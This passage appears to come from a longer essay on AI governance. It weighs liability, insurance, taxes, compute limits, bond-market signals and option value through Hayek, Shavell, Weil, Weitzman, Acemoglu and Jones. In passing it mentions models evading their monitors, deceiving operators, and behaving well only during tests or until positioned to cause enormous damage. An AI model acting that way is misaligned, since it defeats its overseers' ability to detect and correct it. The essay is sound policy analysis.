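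AI researchers' testimony deserves more weight on some questions than on others. A researcher who has watched a model evade its monitors knows something that a legislator does not. Matthew Rahtz of Google writes in a comment on *Pacing the Frontier* that the recent pace has been "a shock" even after three years of testing what models can do. His comment is direct evidence about AI from someone well placed to observe it. But such knowledge doesn't make a researcher an authority on AI policy, just as knowing which houses are empty doesn't make an estate agent an authority on housing policy. The researcher may know very little about how schools, banks or hospitals would cope with faster or slower progress.

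Some of the signatories make a similar point. Edward Hughes, chief scientist of the company Inherent, writes that whether society benefits from AI depends on understanding how large numbers of people use these systems together, which "takes time to acquire". He sees this as a reason to slow automated AI research. An accelerationist could accept his premise and still argue against slowing down, on the grounds that people learn how to live with a technology only by using it. They may both be right, since people can learn a good deal about the models they already have while the companies take longer to develop the next one.

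### Flaws that thousands of people have to fix

Knowledge of how people use AI, what harm it does and how to defend against it is scattered in the way Hayek described. A teacher can notice that pupils have stopped doing their own homework, and a bank clerk can hear a customer describe a phone call from a "grandson" whose voice was fake, without either of them knowing how the model was trained.

Software security involves both this scattered knowledge and the concentrated kind. Dawn Song, a vice-president of AI research at Meta, writes in her comment on *Pacing the Frontier* that AI agents can now discover and exploit flaws in real software. A company with a strong enough model can search thousands of programs for such flaws. The programs' maintainers, who are spread across the world and many of whom are volunteers, have to repair them.

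Anthropic looks for security flaws in this way through its Glasswing project and keeps a public list of what it finds. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (*Infosecurity Magazine*, November 2026) reports a critical review of the list by the security firm VulnCheck. The firm counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, so about 4 per cent of the total were marked as fixed. The true share may be higher, because maintainers may have fixed some flaws before anyone updated the list. Other flaws may have been reported only recently. The count also doesn't measure how dangerous each flaw is.

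Finding a software flaw and repairing it take different knowledge. Suppose a model finds that a program for reading medical images crashes on certain damaged files, and that an attacker could use the crash to take over the computer. The obvious repair is to reject every file that doesn't follow the standard exactly. But the maintainer may remember that an old scanner, still in use at several hospitals, has always produced slightly irregular files, so this repair would stop those hospitals from opening their scans. The model's developer probably doesn't know about the scanner, and neither does any government.

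An agency that tried to write all the repairs itself would fail for Hayek's reasons. But the maintainers can't act on a flaw they haven't heard of, so the company that found it has to tell them. Hayek allowed for this in 1945, when he wrote that a society can either try to give one authority everybody's knowledge or give individuals the additional knowledge they need to fit their plans together. He expected prices to convey most of that additional knowledge. The maintainer could not have learned from a price which files crash the program, so somebody had to send a report.

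The backlog also bears on the question of pace. An official could judge whether AI was finding flaws faster than people could repair them by comparing the number found with the number repaired, without understanding any single flaw. These totals would leave out details such as the hospital's scanner, but they may be more useful than the details for deciding whether defenders need more time before the release of a stronger model.

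Delaying a new model's release to give maintainers more time could be the wrong remedy. If maintainers can use better models to write and check their repairs, making them wait too would slow repairs as well as attacks. A developer could instead give the model to maintainers some weeks before everybody else, which would delay general release without slowing the repairs.

### Questions that experts cannot settle

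Nobody, inside or outside the companies, knows the answers to some of the most important questions, so there is no knowledge to collect. METR's researchers saw evidence about Anthropic that almost nobody else outside the company had seen, and still could not be sure what it meant. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were uncertain too. Publishing the evidence would let more people debate it but might not settle what it means.

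Experts also disagree about what would make AI safer. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton examined 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety work, with the better one in each pair already picked by experts. They estimated that human judges would match the experts' choices 77 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing. For example, a judge who could tell which proposal was better in 54 per cent of pairs and guessed on the rest would average 77 per cent.

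That is a respectable level of agreement for a young field, and it counts against the view that nobody knows anything about AI safety. It still leaves a lot of room for error, because the experts may share a mistake and nobody has yet tried most of the proposals to see whether they prevent harm. AI models did worse as judges. The best one in the study matched the experts 60 per cent of the time. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November 2026 with three newer models, two did about as well as chance and one did worse.

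Hayek's remark about choosing the experts applies strongly here. If an agency funded only one proposal from each pair, a different judge might have picked the other one in roughly a quarter of cases. The agency could reduce the damage by asking several judges, or by funding both proposals when the judges disagree. Making every developer adopt one panel's preferred method would be much riskier, since that would amount to choosing the research path.

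This kind of disagreement matters less for a rule that requires developers to report serious accidents. Researchers who disagree about how to stop a model from deceiving its operators can still agree that the operators should report such deception.

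## Can prices register catastrophic AI risk?

An AI catastrophe, such as the release of a pathogen that someone made with a model's help, meets almost none of the conditions that let the price of tin guide people well. A developer doesn't have to buy the right to put strangers at risk, and even one catastrophe might do too much damage for people to learn from it and adjust.

Courts could fill part of this gap by making the developer pay for harm after it occurs. The developer would treat harm to strangers like any other cost and use its own knowledge to find the cheapest way to prevent it. Marinho would rely on such lawsuits instead of regulation, but a court can't collect more than the developer has.

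### A company that cannot pay

Lawyers call people or firms judgment-proof if they cannot pay for the harm they cause. The economist Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, worked out how this changes their behaviour. One of his examples is an electricity company with $100 million in assets deciding whether to build a nuclear plant. An accident could do billions of dollars of damage, but the company can lose only its $100 million, so it may build a plant that isn't worth the risk.

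Suppose an AI company is worth $500 billion, and its new model has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of harm in the coming year. (These figures are invented.) The expected harm is $10 billion. But the company cannot pay more than it is worth, so its expected liability is only $0.5 billion, or 5 per cent of the expected harm.

The company will therefore release the model if it expects to earn $2 billion from it, even if the model's benefits to everyone else are far too small to justify $10 billion of expected harm. It will also spend too little on safety. A safety measure that costs $1 billion and halves the risk would prevent $5 billion of expected harm, so it is well worth buying. But it would reduce the company's expected liability by only $0.25 billion, so a company that cares only about profit will not buy it.

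In Shavell's model, a firm that spends *x* on care has a probability *p*(*x*) of causing a loss *L*. Society does best if the firm minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*L*. A risk-neutral firm whose assets *y* are less than *L* minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*y* instead. That sum doesn't depend on *L*, so the AI company would be no more careful if the possible harm were $20 trillion. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who has written several proposals on AI liability, makes the same point in Noema about an AI system that kills a million people and bankrupts its maker.

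The example so far assumes strict liability, under which a company pays for harm however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took less than proper care. Shavell found that the problem is less severe under negligence. If a court regards the safety measure as proper care, buying it removes all $0.5 billion of the company's expected liability, not just half. The company would therefore pay up to $0.5 billion for the measure, which is still less than it costs. The court would also have to know what proper care is, and experts often disagree about which safety methods work.

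The people who run AI companies have other reasons to be careful. They would probably hate to kill anyone, they might go to prison, and they could die in the disaster themselves. These reasons restrain them, but don't grow in proportion to the harm. An executive who accepts a 1-in-1,000 risk of death in return for wealth and fame may be choosing reasonably for themselves, but the other people at risk have not agreed to it.

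After extinction, no victims would be left to bring a lawsuit and no court would be left to hear it. The company's owners would lose everything too, but the law could not add to that loss.

### Repairs to liability

Weil's main proposal in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* is to punish companies for near misses. When a small accident shows that a company risked a much larger one, the court would add punitive damages for the disaster that might have happened. The company would then pay for the larger risk while people were still alive to collect the damages.

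In the example above, the company escapes $9.5 billion of the $10 billion in expected harm. If it had a 1-in-20 chance of a near miss each year, the court would have to add $190 billion to the award to make up the difference. If the chance were 1 in 100, the court would have to add $950 billion, which is more than the company is worth. With these figures, the remedy can work fully only if a near miss is at least 19 times as likely as the catastrophe.

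Weil concedes that the scheme cannot deter disasters that are unlikely to produce near misses. For example, a model might behave well until it was in a position to do enormous damage. In a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil also acknowledges that companies might eliminate the warning signs without doing much to prevent the catastrophe. A company might block an amateur's clumsy questions about pathogens, and so prevent the small accidents, while its model could still help an expert. To keep companies from saving much money this way, Weil would base damages on how closely the small harm is tied to the large one, though somebody would have to estimate that connection.

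The proposal should appeal to followers of Hayek, because no official has to decide how to make a model safe. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) argues against three scholars who see liability mainly as a stopgap until proper regulation arrives. But a court would still have to estimate the probability of a disaster that has never happened, and a judge is no better placed to do this than a regulator. The law would also have to change, because American law requires victims to prove negligence and greatly limits punitive damages, according to Weil's summary of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*.

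Compulsory insurance is another possible repair. Weil's framework now includes it, with requirements that increase with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to an announcement of a talk by him (Harvard College, 2026). An AI company would not buy full cover voluntarily, because 95 per cent of the premium would pay for losses it would never have to bear. But if the law required a $10 trillion policy, a fair premium would be $10 billion a year. The $1 billion safety measure would cut that premium by $5 billion, so the company would buy it. Insurers would compete to measure risk accurately, which is the kind of discovery Hayek expected from markets.

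Shavell showed that compulsory liability insurance works only if insurers can tell how careful a company is. If they can't, careless and careful companies pay the same premium, and a fully insured company has no financial reason to take care. In Shavell's example, a utility worth $200 million that has to carry a $1 billion policy may skip inspections and staff training that it would have paid for if its own money had been at risk. An insurer can easily check whether an AI company locks its server rooms, but not whether its training has made a model honest.

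The policy would also be too large for any insurer to pay, since ten trillion dollars is roughly a third of what the American economy produces in a year. Even much smaller AI losses are hard to insure, because a fault in a popular model could lead to thousands of claims at once. Insurers can cover house fires because houses in different cities rarely burn on the same day. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that several large insurers, including AIG and W. R. Berkley, had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Other insurers have begun selling cover for chatbot errors.

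Insurers' AI exclusions are weak evidence about catastrophic risk, because they mostly concern businesses that use AI and ordinary claims, such as defamation or bad advice. They also remove a price signal, since a firm without AI cover can't compare premiums to learn that one product is riskier than another.

A government could instead require AI companies to own enough to pay for the harm they might do. The company in the example would need twenty times its present worth. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that such rules may keep out firms that ought to be allowed to operate. His earlier article describes a chemical plant that could do several million dollars of damage but has an expected damage of only $100,000. A $2 million requirement would exclude an owner who could easily pay the $100,000. Under such a rule, only the richest companies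 could develop AI.

American nuclear power combines private insurance with a limit on liability. Under a 1957 law, each reactor's operator buys insurance and all the operators share the further cost of an accident, up to a total that is now roughly $16 billion. Congress would decide what to do about any damage above that. The law guarantees victims some compensation, but it makes operators judgment-proof beyond the cap and leaves the rest of the risk with taxpayers and victims. The United States therefore also has an agency that licenses and inspects every reactor, which is the kind of control that opponents of AI regulation want to avoid.

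The shared bill is the most promising part of the nuclear model because it gives operators a reason to watch one another, and they understand reactors better than most officials do. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, operators set up an organisation to inspect one another's plants. Five AI companies worth $500 billion each could together pay a quarter of the $10 trillion. But inspecting one another would require them to show rivals their secrets, and established companies could use safety standards to keep newcomers out.

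### What bond markets reveal

A danger could affect prices through investors' forecasts as well as through liability. Investors try to predict the next ten or thirty years and lose money if they are wrong, so asset prices may already reflect what they collectively believe about AI. If so, a government could look at those prices instead of consulting a panel of experts.

*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) points out that share prices are hard to interpret, because the hope of rapid growth may raise them while the fear of extinction lowers them. The paper proposes looking at real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates, which should rise if people expect either outcome. People have less reason to save now if they expect to be much richer in ten years, or dead by then. Borrowers then have to offer higher rates to attract savings.

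A standard formula for the real interest rate, the Ramsey rule, shows how this works:

*r* = *ρ* + *m* + *γg*

Here *ρ* is people's ordinary impatience, *m* is the yearly risk that everyone dies, *g* is the expected growth of consumption, and *γ* measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If *ρ* is 1 per cent, *γ* is 1, growth is 2 per cent and there is no risk of extinction, the rate is 3 per cent. Chow and colleagues define transformative AI that goes well by growth of 30 per cent, which would raise the rate to 31 per cent. With 2 per cent growth and a 10 per cent yearly risk of extinction, the rate would be 13 per cent.

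Actual rates are far lower. When Chow and colleagues first made the argument, in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, they concluded that either transformative AI was decades away or markets were badly wrong. In a March 2026 interview, Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, Halperin put the American thirty-year real rate at 2.75 per cent. This was the highest in over twenty years, but he said it was far below what people in San Francisco's AI industry should expect if markets shared their beliefs.

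Rates rose further during 2026, to around 3 per cent in August, and analysts disagreed about why. Robertson (2026), in *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, reports that many blamed heavy borrowing by governments and technology companies. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and similar firms had issued almost $220 billion of bonds by mid-August, compared with $108 billion in all of 2025. Such borrowing can raise rates even if nobody expects a transformation. According to The News International's *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (2026), strategists at the bank ING attributed about a fifth of the recent rise in long-term yields to AI, mostly to expected growth. Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, blames government deficits instead, because long-term yields barely moved when AI shares fell sharply in early November. Yet MarketWatch's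 *The bond market now has an even bigger fear* (2026) describes yields tumbling during an AI sell-off in October.

Even if economists could isolate AI's effect, the test would be too crude for a regulator. The formula adds the effects of growth and extinction risk together, so a rise of three percentage points could mean that investors expect wealth or that they expect disaster. The test would also miss risks well worth preventing. Even if investors priced a 1-in-1,000 yearly risk of extinction perfectly, the rate would rise by only a tenth of a percentage point, too little for anyone to notice. The American ten-year real yield rose by almost three times as much in ten days of November 2026, from 2.63 to 2.92 per cent, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Real Treasury Yield Reaches 2.92%* (2026).

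To separate the effect of AI from other influences on bond yields, Andrews and Farboodi's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025, revised July 2026) examines US government bonds around 30 dates on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Yields fell, by more than a tenth of a percentage point on some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. To check that this was not luck, they repeated the calculation 5,000 times with dates chosen at random within each year.

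They also divided the releases using Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events. Forecasters moved their expected arrival of general AI closer around 17 of the release dates and further away around the other 13. Yields fell mainly around the 17 dates. Falls this large in the month or so around those dates would happen by chance less than 1 per cent of the time, even after correcting for the number of bonds tested. The evidence is weaker when all the releases are combined and the period is longer.

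These results suggest that investors take AI's wider effects seriously, but yields fell, whereas the theory of Chow and colleagues implies that faster progress should raise them. In a simple model, the fall would mean that each release lowered expected annual growth by about 0.05 percentage points, or lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome (either extinction or an economy so rich that nobody lacks anything) by about 0.1 points. Across all 30 releases, the total would be about 1.5 points of growth or 3 points of probability. Andrews and Farboodi consider these figures surprisingly large and the model's assumptions implausible, so they look at other explanations.

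AI could raise growth but lower interest rates if its profits went to shareholders while the people who buy safe bonds worried about their wages and saved more, as in a 2026 model by the economist Caleb Maresca. Maresca's earlier paper, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), had found that expecting transformative AI could raise rates substantially, because a household's wealth when the technology arrived would decide how much AI labour it controlled. Kung, Lustig and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* (2026), also doubt that falling yields mean lower growth, arguing that growth from AI would improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer. Andrews and Farboodi found little sign of this in the price of insurance against an American default. Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), however, finds that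 yields rise around releases of models that anyone can download.

Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that the kind of growth people expect also matters. If AI mainly makes existing goods cheaper, people have less reason to save. But someone who expects to be able to buy a treatment in 2040 that adds twenty healthy years of life has a good reason to save for it.

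Hayek admired how users of tin could respond correctly to a change in its price without knowing the cause. A government cannot respond to a change in interest rates this way, because it would need to know whether investors expect a boom, a disaster or a budget deficit.

### Bets that nobody can collect

A more direct approach would be to let people bet on extinction. Suppose a contract pays $1 million if AI kills everyone before 2040. Even a buyer who thinks this is very likely should pay nothing for the contract, because nobody would be alive to spend the money. Its price would be zero whatever people believed.

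Andrews and Farboodi show that this problem extends to ordinary assets. If money is worthless after extinction, a 10 per cent risk of extinction before 2040 lowers the value of every asset that pays out in 2040 by the same proportion, whether it is a share or a bond. Comparing their prices therefore reveals nothing about that risk. Only the interest rate, which compares the value of money now with money later, can reveal it.

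A pessimist can bet on catastrophe by taking the money up front. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan gave $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who thinks AI will probably kill everyone. Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if the world had not ended by 2030. This is in effect a loan at about 5.5 per cent a year. Its terms depend on what each side believes about AI, but also on how much the borrower wants the money now and whether the lender trusts him to repay. A pessimist who wanted to bet millions would have to find someone willing to lend that much.

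This also weakens the incentive to investigate. In Grossman and Stiglitz's model, traders pay for research because they can profit before everyone else learns the result. An investor who discovered that a new AI system could kill everyone could bet that interest rates will rise, but would profit only if other investors became frightened while there was still time to spend the gain. Investors therefore have the least incentive to look for disasters that would come without warning, because that research would earn them nothing.

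Markets can price smaller disasters better. Investors in a catastrophe bond receive high interest but lose their money if, for example, a hurricane of a stated strength hits Florida. The interest they demand shows roughly how likely they think the hurricane is. Similar bonds could cover AI accidents that cost a few billion dollars, and a prediction market could take bets on such an accident happening by 2030. These prices would help insurers, and perhaps the courts in Weil's scheme, but insurers and courts would have to guess how the chance of a small accident relates to the chance of a much larger one.

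### Setting the missing price

If no market supplies a price for the danger, a government could set one. Economists have recommended taxes on harmful side effects since Arthur Pigou proposed them in 1920, and Hayek accepted that damage not reflected in prices needs "some substitute" for the price mechanism. The AI company in the example would pay a tax of $9.5 billion a year, the part of the expected harm it does not already bear.

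A follower of Hayek would ask how officials could know that figure. If the risk were 1 in 10,000, the right tax would be $0.95 billion, and if it were 1 in 100, $95 billion. With smoke, officials can measure soot and count hospital admissions, but there are no records of AI catastrophes. A fixed tax would also do nothing to make the company more careful. To reward the company for halving the risk, the government would have to halve the tax, so it would need to re-estimate each company's risk whenever something changed.

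This is a strong objection to trusting any particular figure but a weaker argument for having no tax, because a tax of zero is right only if there is no uncompensated risk. In the simplest textbook model, the cost of a wrong tax grows with the square of the error, so any tax below twice the right amount is better than none. A government that charged $9.5 billion when it should have charged $0.95 billion would do much more harm than one that charged nothing. But if officials thought the three risks above equally likely, the best tax in that model would be their average, about $35 billion. Uncertainty raises the best tax here because the worst case is so much more expensive than the others.

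Accelerationists can reply that AI also has benefits its makers are not paid for. If a model helps chemists find a cheap new antibiotic, most of the gain goes to patients. When these benefits exceed $9.5 billion, the company may be building too little AI, and a tax on releasing models would make this worse. That is a good argument against taxing AI as such, but the benefits don't make the company more careful. It still saves only $0.25 billion by buying a safety measure that prevents $5 billion of harm.

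Another reply draws on the economist Ronald Coase's *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), which argued that people can often bargain over harm without a tax. If a factory's smoke costs a laundry $5,000 and a filter costs $1,000, the laundry can pay for the filter even if the law allows the smoke. Coase also stressed that protecting one side harms the other, as stopping the smoke would hurt the factory. In the same way, slowing AI hurts the people it would have helped.

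Eight billion people could also buy the $1 billion AI safety measure for 12.5 cents each, which would save each of them an average of 62.5 cents in expected harm. But it would cost more than 12.5 cents to find each person and collect the money, and each person would gain by letting the others pay. Coase knew that bargaining is often too expensive when many people are involved, and accepted that government regulation may sometimes work better. A few large parties, such as banks, cloud providers and big customers, could still bargain by writing safety conditions into their contracts with AI companies, though they would do so mainly to protect themselves.

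Instead of setting a price through a tax, a government could limit a quantity, such as the computing power that companies may use to train models. The economist Martin Weitzman compared the two methods in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974). When officials do not know how much companies value what they are regulating, they cannot be sure how much companies will use under a tax or how much a limit will cost them. Weitzman asked whether misjudging the quantity or the cost does more damage.

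Let *c* be how quickly the value of another unit of computing power falls as companies use more, and *b* how quickly the expected harm from another unit rises. If officials' estimates of the unit's value to companies are typically wrong by *σ*, the average advantage of a tax over a limit is

*σ*²(*c* − *b*) / 2*c*²

Suppose *σ* is $2 billion and *c* is $1 billion. If *b* is $0.5 billion, so that harm rises slowly, a tax is better by $1 billion. If *b* is $3 billion, a limit is better by $4 billion. A tax that is slightly too low lets companies use more computing power than the government intended. The excess matters little if each extra unit is only slightly more dangerous than the last, but it matters a great deal if it takes companies past a point where the danger rises steeply, for instance because models can then improve themselves without human help.

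Uncertainty about the size of the harm does not by itself favour a tax or a limit, because it makes both equally likely to be wrong. It favours a limit if computing power becomes more valuable and more dangerous at the same time, as it might if somebody found a much better training method. Under a tax, companies would then use more computing power just when they should use less. But better training methods would also let companies build a more dangerous model within the limit, so officials would have to keep revising it. To set either a tax or a limit, officials also need some idea of where the danger rises steeply, and nobody knows that yet.

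A government that limited computing power could still use prices to allocate it, by auctioning permits and letting companies trade them. Officials would set the total without needing to know which company had the best use for it, just as nobody in the tin market had to know all three firms' losses. However, the price of a permit would reflect what computing power is worth to companies, not how dangerously they would use it, so the most reckless company might outbid the rest. There would also be only a handful of bidders, and in laboratory experiments, prices strayed from the competitive level when a few traders had market power.

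## Does trial and error work when an error cannot be undone?

One way to find out where AI becomes dangerous is to keep releasing models and see what goes wrong. Hayek gave the general argument for learning this way in a 1968 lecture at Kiel, published in English as *Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (Hayek, 2002).

### Competition and disappointment

Hayek thought market competition, like a race, is useful only because nobody knows the outcome beforehand. People don't know which goods are worth making or who can make them most cheaply, so the results have to surprise them, and some of the surprises are unpleasant. Suppose two bakers open shops on the same street. Each expects to sell 300 loaves a day, but customers there buy only 400 in total. At least one baker will be disappointed and bake less or close, and anyone who was thinking of opening a third bakery will look elsewhere. People's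 plans come to fit together because the ones that don't fit fail, a process Hayek called negative feedback, which is also how a thermostat works.

Hayek admitted that finding things out through the market costs a great deal. But he thought the market should be compared with methods people could actually use, such as letting only approved firms make a product, rather than with an all-knowing mind, which isn't available. He had no doubt that the market did better than those methods.

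Andreessen and Thierer both apply the idea of discovery to new technology. Hayek said in the lecture that he was leaving aside competition's role in technical progress, and most of the facts he had in mind were local and temporary, like the demand for bread on one street. Still, the extension is natural. *Competition as an Ambiguous Discovery Procedure* (Witt, 2013) treats the creation of new knowledge through innovation as part of Hayek's case for markets.

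The bakery example works because when one baker goes bankrupt, everyone else carries on and the street still has bread, even if that baker never recovers. Hayek claimed only that competition improves the prospects of people in general, not those of every individual.

Hayek described competition as "a kind of impersonal coercion", because firms have to copy a rival's improvements or lose their customers. If a rival's shortcuts don't harm customers, firms may have to copy those too. An AI company that spends six months testing a model can lose business to one that spends six weeks.

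### Resilience and anticipation

The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky built a theory of safety on trial and error. In April 1979, four days after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, he wrote a letter to *American Scientist* explaining why the accident hadn't changed his mind. In the letter, *Trial Without Error* (Wildavsky, 1979), he objected to the demand that nobody try anything new without a guarantee that it will do no harm. He was certain that the steam engine would never have passed such a test. Such a guarantee is extremely expensive because somebody has to rule out one imagined danger after another. The first models of a machine are rarely reliable, and they become safer as people use them and correct the faults, so fewer trials leave more faults uncorrected.

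Wildavsky, in *Searching for Safety* (1988), distinguished two ways of dealing with danger. Anticipation means predicting and preventing dangers before they do damage. Resilience means coping with dangers once they appear, and learning from them. Forbidding a drug until its maker has proved it safe is anticipation, whereas an industry that can quickly develop drugs for a new disease gives a society resilience. Wildavsky thought modern societies relied too much on anticipation. He argued that they can't tell which of the many dangers they imagine are real, so they waste money on the wrong ones and have less left when something unexpected happens.

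That money matters, because Wildavsky believed that "richer is safer". He compared a 1971 earthquake in Los Angeles, which killed few people, with a slightly weaker one in Managua the next year, which killed thousands. Wealth pays for stronger buildings and better hospitals, though the comparison isn't entirely fair, since the second earthquake struck directly beneath the city. According to CEI's *Risks in the Modern World*, he concluded that a safety regulation must at least save more people than it kills. For example, if every $50 million of lost income led to one extra death (an invented figure), a rule that cost $1 billion a year would have to save more than twenty lives a year.

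Thierer has said that *Searching for Safety* inspired his own book, *Permissionless Innovation*. Letting experiments go ahead unless somebody can show a serious threat is a sensible default for most inventions. It is harder to defend if nobody could convincingly prove the threat until the harm had happened.

In his letter, Wildavsky accepted that a society that relied on resilience alone would be overwhelmed, and he proposed guarding against only the most likely or most dangerous evils. A year earlier, in *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) wrote that if the slightest error could lead to catastrophe, people would need to anticipate the difficulties they could not recover from.

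Wildavsky also said he would want to limit nuclear power if it seemed likely to dominate the energy industry, because a society with several sources of energy can manage if one fails. This reasoning is a problem for people who use his work to defend the fastest possible spread of AI. Hospitals that use different methods can learn from each other's mistakes, but if they all use the same model, a fault in it may affect all of them at once.

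Resilience also requires that some means of recovery survive the disaster. *Carrying the Fire*, an essay on Wildavsky, makes this point through Cormac McCarthy's novel *The Road*, in which a father and son wander the country after an unexplained disaster. The father lives by trial and error, opening one locked cellar after another, but he can learn only from his own senses because no markets or institutions remain to pass on what other people have found out.

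### What waiting is worth

Economists can calculate whether waiting for more information is worth the cost. Suppose, using invented figures, that a company has built a model that is probably safe. Releasing it has a 0.9 probability of gaining society $10 billion and a 0.1 probability of causing a $200 billion loss that nobody can stop or repair. Releasing it now would lose society $11 billion on average, because the expected gain is $9 billion and the expected loss is $20 billion. If waiting a year for more testing cost $2 billion and showed for certain whether the model was dangerous, the company would release it only if it was safe. Society would then gain $7 billion on average, after subtracting the cost of waiting.

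If people can withdraw the model in time to limit the loss to $10 billion, immediate release becomes the better choice. It is worth $8 billion on average, $1 billion more than waiting. Wildavsky's argument works well in cases like this, where a small loss reveals the fault while people can still correct it. If the extra year would reveal nothing, waiting costs $2 billion and brings no benefit. In that case, the company should release the model at once if people can limit the loss, and not at all if they can't.

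Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, introduced this kind of reasoning for decisions about developing land, and the economist Claude Henry published a similar analysis the same year. Someone who leaves a wilderness alone can still build on it later. Someone who builds on it can't bring it back after learning that people valued it more than expected. The chance to decide later, with better information, is therefore worth something in itself, and economists call this option value. In a simplified version of the formula in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997), it is

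E[max(*R*, 0)] − max(E[*R*], 0)

where *R* is the uncertain result of releasing the model, zero is the result of not releasing it, and E means the average. The first term is what society can expect if it decides after learning the truth, and the second is what it can expect if it decides now. When nobody can stop the loss, the option value is 9 − 0, or $9 billion, which easily justifies paying $2 billion to wait. When people can limit the loss, it is 9 − 8, or only $1 billion.

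Waiting can be best even when immediate release would pass an ordinary cost-benefit analysis. If the possible loss were $50 billion, immediate release would gain $4 billion on average, but waiting would gain $7 billion. With these figures, waiting is better whenever the possible loss exceeds $20 billion.

Option value is not a general argument for caution. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, quote the original paper's warning that an irreversible action may still be the right one, even after its benefits are reduced to allow for irreversibility. The OECD also stresses that the calculation requires an opportunity to learn more.

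Real tests also miss some dangerous models. Suppose the test never flagged a safe model but missed half of the dangerous ones. A model that passed would still have about a 5 per cent chance of being dangerous, and releasing it would lose roughly $1 billion on average. To be worth $2 billion, the test would have to catch more than 65 per cent of dangerous models. A model that behaved well only during tests would be particularly hard to catch.

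### How fast to adopt a dangerous technology

Acemoglu, the economist whose essay on AI's harms Marinho attacked, has since applied this reasoning to AI with Lensman. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) describes an economy in which every industry can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses. If it does, every industry using it suffers damage in proportion to the technology's power, and some industries can't switch back. For instance, schools that depend on language models may be unable to give them up even once it is clear that pupils are learning less.

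At first nobody knows whether the technology is disastrous, but each year without a disaster makes that less likely. In the main example there is a 20 per cent chance that it is disastrous, and if it is, the disaster takes twenty years on average to arrive. After twenty years without a disaster, the chance that the technology is disastrous has fallen to about 8 per cent, and after forty years to about 3 per cent. An industry should switch when its yearly gain from the new technology exceeds the product of the chance of a disaster that year, the chance of being unable to switch back, and the loss from being stuck.

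Industries should therefore adopt the technology gradually, starting with those where it could do the least damage. In the example, the old technology improves by 2 per cent a year, half of the industries using the new one cannot switch back, and the damage ranges from one to five times an industry's output. If the new technology improves by 2.6 per cent a year, full adoption should take about forty years.

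If the technology improves by 3.8 per cent a year, adoption should take almost sixty years. Acemoglu and Lensman give two reasons why a technology that improves faster should be adopted more slowly. A more powerful technology does more damage if it goes wrong. And when output grows quickly, most of the benefits lie far in the future, so a few years' delay loses little of the total. In industries where the damage would be smaller than the output, faster improvement is instead a reason to adopt sooner.

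Without regulation, firms in the model adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. The wrong industries may also adopt it first, since AI-written disinformation could be profitable for a social media company but disastrous for a democracy. A government could tax each industry's use of the technology, or temporarily ban it in the industries where it could do the most harm. To set the tax, officials would have to estimate the damage an industry doesn't bear, but they could leave firms to judge the benefits, which Hayek would have approved of.

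The forty-year figure is not a timetable, and Acemoglu and Lensman ask readers to interpret their conclusions with caution. In their model, people learn about the danger equally fast whether every industry uses the technology or none does. They defend this assumption by saying that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption, but they acknowledge that early use might speed up learning or increase the risk. If people could learn only by using the technology, they would learn nothing during forty years of waiting.

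The model also assumes that the disaster is equally likely in any year, however powerful the technology has become, which may make the model too optimistic. If the disaster could come only from a much more capable AI, twenty years of weaker systems without a disaster would be poor evidence that the stronger ones were safe.

### How much risk is growth worth?

The disaster in that model leaves most of the economy intact. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones considers extinction instead. He imagines an AI that makes the economy grow by 10 per cent a year but has a 1 per cent chance each year of killing everyone. He asks how long people should run it before they switch it off and live with the wealth they have gained.

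Jones starts from what Americans are willing to pay to reduce their risk of dying. This implies that a year of life is worth about $250,000, or roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. People should keep running the AI as long as

*m* × *v* ≤ *g*

where *v* is the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption, and *m* and *g* are again the yearly risk of extinction and the growth rate. At the start, 1 per cent times 6 is 6 per cent, less than the 10 per cent growth, so they should go ahead. But *v* rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and extra consumption adds less to their lives. They should stop when it reaches 10.

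How soon that happens depends on *γ*, the rate at which extra consumption loses its value, which also measures risk aversion. If *γ* is 1, people should run the AI for forty years, which would make them 55 times richer but carry a 1-in-3 chance of extinction. If *γ* is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57 per cent richer and have run a 4 per cent risk. If the yearly risk is 2 per cent instead of 1, they should never start, whether *γ* is 1, 2 or 3.

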